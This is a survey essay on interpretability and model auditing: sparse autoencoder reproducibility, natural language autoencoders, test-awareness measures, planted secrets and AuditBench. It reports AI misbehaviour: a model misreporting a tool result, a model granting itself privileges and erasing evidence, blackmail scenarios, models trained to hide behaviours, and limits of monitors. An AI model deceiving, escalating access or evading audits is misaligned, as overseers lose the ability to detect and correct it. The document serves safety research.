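Complicated maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. This failure is a useful warning sign, because an account of how the model handles names should work for new ones. In another task, one implausible algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their maps were not powerful enough for it. The theorem therefore means that a match found with a very flexible map is poor evidence about the network, but not that people will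 find a convincing match for anything they try.

This leads to the dilemma in the paper's title. Allowing only linear maps may miss what the network represents nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that networks represent some things that way. But if we allow every map, nearly any reading fits the network. Researchers faced the same choice between simple and powerful probes, and according to Sutter and colleagues, they never found a principled answer.

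### Dictionaries that disagree

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders don't have to choose an algorithm. Many have hoped the autoencoders would reveal the features a model really uses. If a network had one correct list of features and autoencoders found it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same list.

Paulo and Belrose tested this with Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They paired the entries of the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once by comparing the weights that detect each entry and once by comparing the weights that rebuild the activation from it. They counted an entry as shared if both comparisons gave it the same partner and the two entries pointed in much the same direction (a cosine of at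 least 0.7).

Only 42% of the entries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, 30% were shared. Even when nine autoencoders were trained, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and in an automatic test this description predicted its activity well. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. Someone who trained only one autoencoder could therefore miss interpretable features. On average, though, the automatically written descriptions scored higher for shared entries than for unshared ones.

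Agreement also depends on the researcher's choices. Longer training increased it and larger dictionaries reduced it. Earlier studies with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% agreement for GPT-2. Autoencoders that used a penalty to keep entries inactive agreed more than those with a fixed limit on the number of active entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features "truly used" by the model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

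The evidence supports this conclusion about dictionaries well, but it doesn't show that the network has no correct list of features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known directions, so a correct list existed, yet most of their autoencoders missed more than 90% of it. Two dictionaries can therefore disagree because one or both are incomplete.

Two dictionaries may also divide the same information differently. One might have an entry for "French recipe" where another has separate entries for "French" and "recipe". In the tiny network, the pairs (h1, h2) and (h1 − h2, h2) contain exactly the same information, but the directions for the count, h1, and OR, h1 − h2, are 45 degrees apart. Comparing entries one by one can therefore make dictionaries look more different than they are.

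### How to choose, and when to bother

The simplest remedy is to restrict the maps. Allowing only linear maps rules out those that perform the computation themselves, but it admits both accounts of the tiny network. The linear maps that Sutter and colleagues used are stricter. They can only rotate or reflect the activation, so they preserve right angles. If each variable has to be a position along a direction, this rule accepts h1 and h2, which are at right angles, and excludes the pair h1 − h2 and h2. It therefore favors the counting account. Following the rule would lead everyone to the same account, but nothing we know about the network suggests that right angles reflect how it works, so the rule gives us no reason to think that account is truer.

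Another approach is to judge explanations as scientists judge theories. In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi collected standards from the philosophy of science for this purpose. The standards include accuracy, simplicity, the ability to unify many observations, and being *hard to vary*, which means that we can't change parts of the explanation without making it fit the facts less well. This last standard gives us a good reason to reject Sutter's most flexible maps, because they could have matched any algorithm equally well and so are about as easy to vary as possible.

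Simplicity is less decisive, because we could call either account simpler. The OR account needs only yes-or-no variables, while the counting account uses only existing units as variables. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation.

Unification doesn't separate the two accounts either. Suppose we extend the tiny network to three inputs, so that the output is 1 when an odd number of them are on, by adding the unit h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and including x3 in the other two sums. The output becomes

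y = h1 − 2·h2 + 2·h3

which is again a count with corrections. But it also equals "at least one is on" minus "at least two are on" plus "all three are on", which extends the OR account just as neatly.

The remaining option is to accept several explanations, provided they make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists do this with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe a moving body in different terms but predict the same motion. Chalmers also expects a system to have more than one good explanation, since an account of its algorithm may be better for prediction and an account of its goals may be easier to understand. Accepting both accounts of the tiny network seems right, because each can be converted into the other without loss.

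People can still make mistakes if they combine such accounts carelessly. Suppose an engineer reads "switch off AND" in a report based on the OR account. If the engineer keeps the count fixed, the output will be 2 instead of 1. Stating which activation to change prevents this mistake, much as stating Fahrenheit or Celsius prevents confusion about a temperature.

Some readings agree only on the cases that somebody has tried. "The output is 1 when the inputs differ" and "the output is 1 when the inputs add up to 1" are both true in all four rows of the table. But if a faulty switch sends a 2 while the other sends 0, the inputs differ and the output is 2 − 2 = 0, so the first reading is wrong. Sutter's complicated maps, which failed on new names, have the same defect. Testing readings on unusual inputs is therefore more useful than collecting more agreement on ordinary ones.

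Other readings agree about all the arithmetic but differ about whether it represents, for example, two switches or two witnesses. Finding out where the network is installed will settle this, but more experiments on it won't. Whether a model wants a reward or wants to comply is harder to settle, because no wiring diagram contains the answer. The question still matters because a model that wants the reward may ignore people's wishes when they conflict with getting it. If two accounts of the model's goals predicted the same behavior in every situation, including those no tester could set up, an investigator could use either without losing anything.

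## What partial readings have achieved in model audits

Auditors often do not need a single correct account of a model. They look for hidden or unintended behavior, usually before a company releases the model, and a partial reading of its activations may suggest an explanation to test, detect a problem that somebody has already described, or support a claim that the model has no serious problem. A suggestion can be wrong nine times out of ten and still be useful if it is easy to check. A detector is useful only if auditors know roughly how often it misses the problem or raises a false alarm. Auditors can claim that a model has no serious problem only if their method would have found one.

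### Suggesting an explanation

The clearest example is the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian to an English message. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions began referring to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne".

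They then counted the languages named in the NLA's descriptions of five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the coming reply appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, while other foreign languages rarely appeared, so the NLA was not simply prone to mentioning foreign languages.

The model seemed to be guessing users' native languages from very slight clues. It could have learned this from the half-translated training examples that the researchers later found.

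Anyone with the data can read the faulty examples, so there is no need to trust the NLA at this point. Strictly proving that the examples caused the switching would require retraining the model without them. It is also hard to tell how much the NLA contributed, since someone who had seen only the odd replies could have searched the data for English prompts with Russian answers. But the NLA's descriptions gave a specific reason to look for translated prompts.

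In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

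They checked this with a slower method, which estimates how strongly each feature of a sparse autoencoder affects the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, already active while the model read the question, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92. This supports the claim that the model used its own earlier answer, but it doesn't test the claim about deception, which an auditor would care about more.

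The same gap appears in more serious cases. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an audit in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. People could find the exploit and the cleanup in the record of the model's actions. The NLA added a motive, which the record alone could not confirm.

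### Measuring a suspicion nobody can look up

Companies test models in simulated situations where the models could do harm. The results are misleading if a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. In one simulation, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

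There is no record of the model's beliefs to compare this measure with, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the measure changed in the same direction. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of the model's response and used a language model to classify whether each description referred to a test. They counted the transcript as "aware" if at least one description did.

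The researchers began by comparing tests with ordinary use. Most of these figures come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), and the one for internal coding sessions comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% |
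| Ordinary conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

The 4% was two sessions out of 50, and both were conversations about designing tests. Ten of the 16 tests had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected anything.

The researchers also made a steering vector from a prompt telling the model that it was being tested. Adding this vector to the activations raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

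The percentages depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens per transcript. If descriptions were independent, 26% of transcripts would count as aware even if only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned a test. With five tokens per transcript, the same 0.6% would make about 3% of transcripts count as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare one test or condition with another.

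The measure also misses some cases of awareness. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention suspicion even at tokens right next to a written suspicion.

Šekrst and Geld grant that the checks show some state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. A state can do that without being a belief that someone is running a test. One description of a SWE-bench transcript called it "consistent with swebench task format", and a model might recognize that format as we recognize a crossword, without concluding that anybody will mark the answers. The checks also don't establish that the recognition changes what the model does. But tracking is enough for finding out which tests look artificial to a model, and the evidence for tracking is fairly good.

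Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object to the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, because the question could prompt the model to draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time, and a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that a linear probe might work as well as an NLA.

### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can supply the missing ground truth by planting a secret in a model. In a version of the game Taboo, they finetune a model to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. An activation oracle then receives the activations at the marker where the model's reply begins and the question "What is the secret word?"

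Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four audit tasks. On the fourth, which involved a hidden constraint on the model's answers, auditors did better by prompting the model until its answers revealed the constraint. The researchers had trained the oracles only on the original models, before anyone added the secrets, so the method also worked on models that had since been modified.

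NLAs also carry over to finetuned models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on 12 Taboo models, in which descriptions named the secret word at 14–27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave an NLA the difference between the Taboo model's activations and the original model's, the same subtraction Minder and colleagues had used on finetuned models. They recovered the word for most of the models. Extra training on such differences improved the results, even for Taboo models left out of that training.

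The secret word never appears in the text, so a verbalizer that only copied the text could not pass these tests. A verbalizer could still guess the word from the hints, so a fair comparison would include a reader who sees the hints but not the activations. These audits are also easier than real ones because the auditor already knows that there is a secret and that it is a word.

### An audit with a hidden motive

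Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditor a less specific task, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks and colleagues had deliberately misaligned in 2025. Marks's team had first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

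The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the target and use whatever other tools the experimenters allowed. It succeeded only if its final report established that the target knew its habits were documented biases of reward models, not merely that it had habits such as the chocolate.

Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of runs, and auditors without one succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found descriptions of the habit as an example of known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but nothing about reward models.

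How much the NLA helped depended on which training data the auditors could search. Auditors who could search only the early training documents often looked up "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once, so the NLA didn't help and was nearly a distraction. Auditors with all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched the later stages, which didn't contain the study. The NLA raised their success rate, and it was also useful when the evidence was missing.

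This NLA had never trained on the documents about the Oxford study, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it already contained information about the study. The verbalizer may have supplied that information itself instead of reading it from the activations, as Li and colleagues found with other verbalizers. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find out what the target has learned, because the information came from the target. But it matters if the auditor reports that the target was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe.

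The experimenters also chose a layer that an auditor who didn't already know about the motive would have had no reason to prefer. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model named individual biases but never connected them with reward models.

A real auditor could run the audit repeatedly. If each run had a 13% chance of success and the runs were independent, ten runs would have a 75% chance of at least one success. The auditor would still have to check each of the ten reports in some other way to find a correct one.

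### What auditors find by asking

A larger comparison suggests that auditors who cannot look inside a model can find more than the 3% figure implies. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. These included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy advice. Further training taught the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behavior.

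| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many messages the target wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many replies whose opening words were fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Chat, and vectors meant to steer the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only through the model's inputs and outputs, though they need more control over the format than a normal user has. Each used a helper model to write varied prompts. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than chat.

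Tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, investigators did slightly worse with these tools than without them. The researchers tested activation oracles, which were among the best tools of this kind, but not NLAs.

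One hidden behavior was skepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one of the models that had it, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an oracle and 15 with either of two input-output tools. But another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the activation tools helped to reveal that. The investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs by having the model write the user's messages, which worked because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

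Investigators sometimes failed to follow up on good clues. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. Part of the difficulty in turning readings into successful audits therefore comes from the auditor, and better auditors may reduce it.

*AuditBench* is not an independent assessment, since some of its authors work at Anthropic and others were in the company's fellowship program. However, its main result was unfavorable to the kind of tool Anthropic has invested in.

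*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favorable result. In its experiments, a language model predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change the target model's behavior. Using only the transcript, three predictors scored about 0.8 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. None improved when it could also use activation-based tools, including NLAs and sparse autoencoders, and one got worse.

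Denamganaï argues that a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only when the transcript doesn't settle the question. A planted habit affects what a model says, so well-chosen prompts will eventually reveal it, leaving little for the activations to add. Activations should add most where the model's behavior reveals nothing.

More capable auditors can learn more from a transcript. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book, and the native language of somebody writing in English. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not report when given the text. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using only the text, was more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source.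 An auditor more capable than the target may therefore gain little from the target's activations. Activations may be more useful when a company audits its best model, because no stronger reader is available.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested questions closer to an auditor's work. They gave Qwen a series of multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then put the mark beside a wrong option in the last one. When Qwen answered wrongly, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge had to determine this from an NLA description of Qwen's activation. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the judge's accuracy much. The activation may not contain the answer, since it records what happened with the mark present, not what would have happened without it.

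Longer training made some results worse. The NLA became less likely to reveal how Qwen had solved a math problem, although its reconstructions kept improving. A better reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that an NLA is more useful to auditors or its descriptions more accurate.

### How much a clean audit is worth

Suppose that a fraction p of models have a hidden goal, and that an audit finds such a goal with probability s and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden goal anyway is

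p·(1 − s) / (p·(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and s is 15%, roughly the success rate with NLAs, a clean audit reduces the probability only from 10% to 8.6%. With s at 58%, the best figure in *AuditBench*, it falls to 4.5%, and with s at 99% to 0.1%. At a 15% success rate, an NLA is a useful source of suggestions, but a clean audit with one provides almost no reassurance.

Running the audit ten times may not help, because the runs may not fail independently. If the NLA reads a layer where the goal doesn't show up, every run will miss it. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging neighboring activations first. This helped catch invented facts that ran over many tokens, as long as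 the average didn't extend beyond the invented passage. But it hid the secret word in Taboo models, because the word appeared mostly at one position.

The largest uncertainty is s, because researchers can measure it only for problems they have planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because narrow finetuning leaves readable traces. Training might also teach a model to produce activations that mislead anyone reading them, in which case a reading that found no problem would be least reliable for the most dangerous models.

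### Complete understanding or useful tools

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, rather like a medical scan. He argued that people should not give great power to systems whose workings nobody understands, and that behavior alone may not reveal deception.

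This is close to what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a model and predict its behavior from its internal algorithms. Supporters argue that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure. They propose starting with tests that current methods can pass and making the tests stricter over time. The work is very expensive for large models, and even Leo Gao, who argued for it in 2025, says that today's tools fall far short of its goal.

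In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team had come to doubt that complete reverse-engineering would succeed soon enough. It also worried that researchers could not tell whether they were making progress without a task with a measurable result. It proposed starting from a safety problem in current models, trying the simplest method first, and using internal methods where they work better. This approach fits the evidence from audits so far, in which prompting often worked better than internal methods, though reading activations helped in particular cases.

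In a November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues recommend pragmatic work for immediate safety measures and ambitious work for anyone whose long-term goal is to guarantee that harmful behavior is absent, without declaring either approach better overall. They add that a model's own reports may help researchers form hypotheses but can never establish that harmful behavior is absent.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what interpretability should be used for. The pragmatic side has the better evidence when the goal is to suggest explanations or detect known problems. The ambitious side is right about what a guarantee would require, but nobody has met those requirements for a large model. A company that must decide next month whether to release a model can only combine several imperfect checks and account for the risk that remains.

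In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose looking for regularities in training instead of taking finished models apart. They argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are opaque, since researchers can already measure everything in them. They hope for a theory like the physics of gases, which predicts temperature and pressure without following each molecule. Such a theory could give interpretability firmer foundations. But they expect it to predict averages well, and an auditor needs to know about the worst case in one particular model.

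### Reasoning in vectors

Auditors rely heavily on the text a model writes for itself before it answers. This text is incomplete and sometimes misleading. For example, the reward that led Opus 4.6 to give even numbers never appeared in its text. Still, anyone can read the text, and it labels nearly every step between the question and the answer.

A model that reasons in text must turn its state into a word before it continues. If h is the vector at the end of one step, the next step begins with

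x_next = E(token), where the token is chosen using softmax(W_U · h)

Here W_U scores the vocabulary, as in the logit lens, and E looks up the chosen token's starting vector. Designers could remove this bottleneck and feed the vector straight back in:

x_next = h

Vectors are attractive because they can carry far more information than words. Choosing one of 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits. A vector of 5,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 80,000 bits, although a model would probably use only a small part of that capacity.

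At a step that consists only of a vector, the reader would have no text to work with, and other methods would lose much of their support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used text both to start their verbalizers, from summaries, and to measure false claims, by comparing descriptions with it. A lens could still turn the vector into scores for tokens, but the scores could mean less because the model might not be preparing to output any text at that point.

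Some context would remain, because the question and the answer would still be in words, and researchers could still change a vector and observe what happened to the answer. They might also be able to use an NLA trained on an earlier model from the same family that reasoned in text. How well this worked would depend on how similar the two models were, and a model free to reason without words might not have internal states that resemble those of a model that had to use them.

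Written reasoning can also become less useful without disappearing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that readers were less able to catch misbehavior from the text. An auditor of such a model has more need to read its activations, but can rely less on its written reasoning to check a verbalizer's description of the model's plans.
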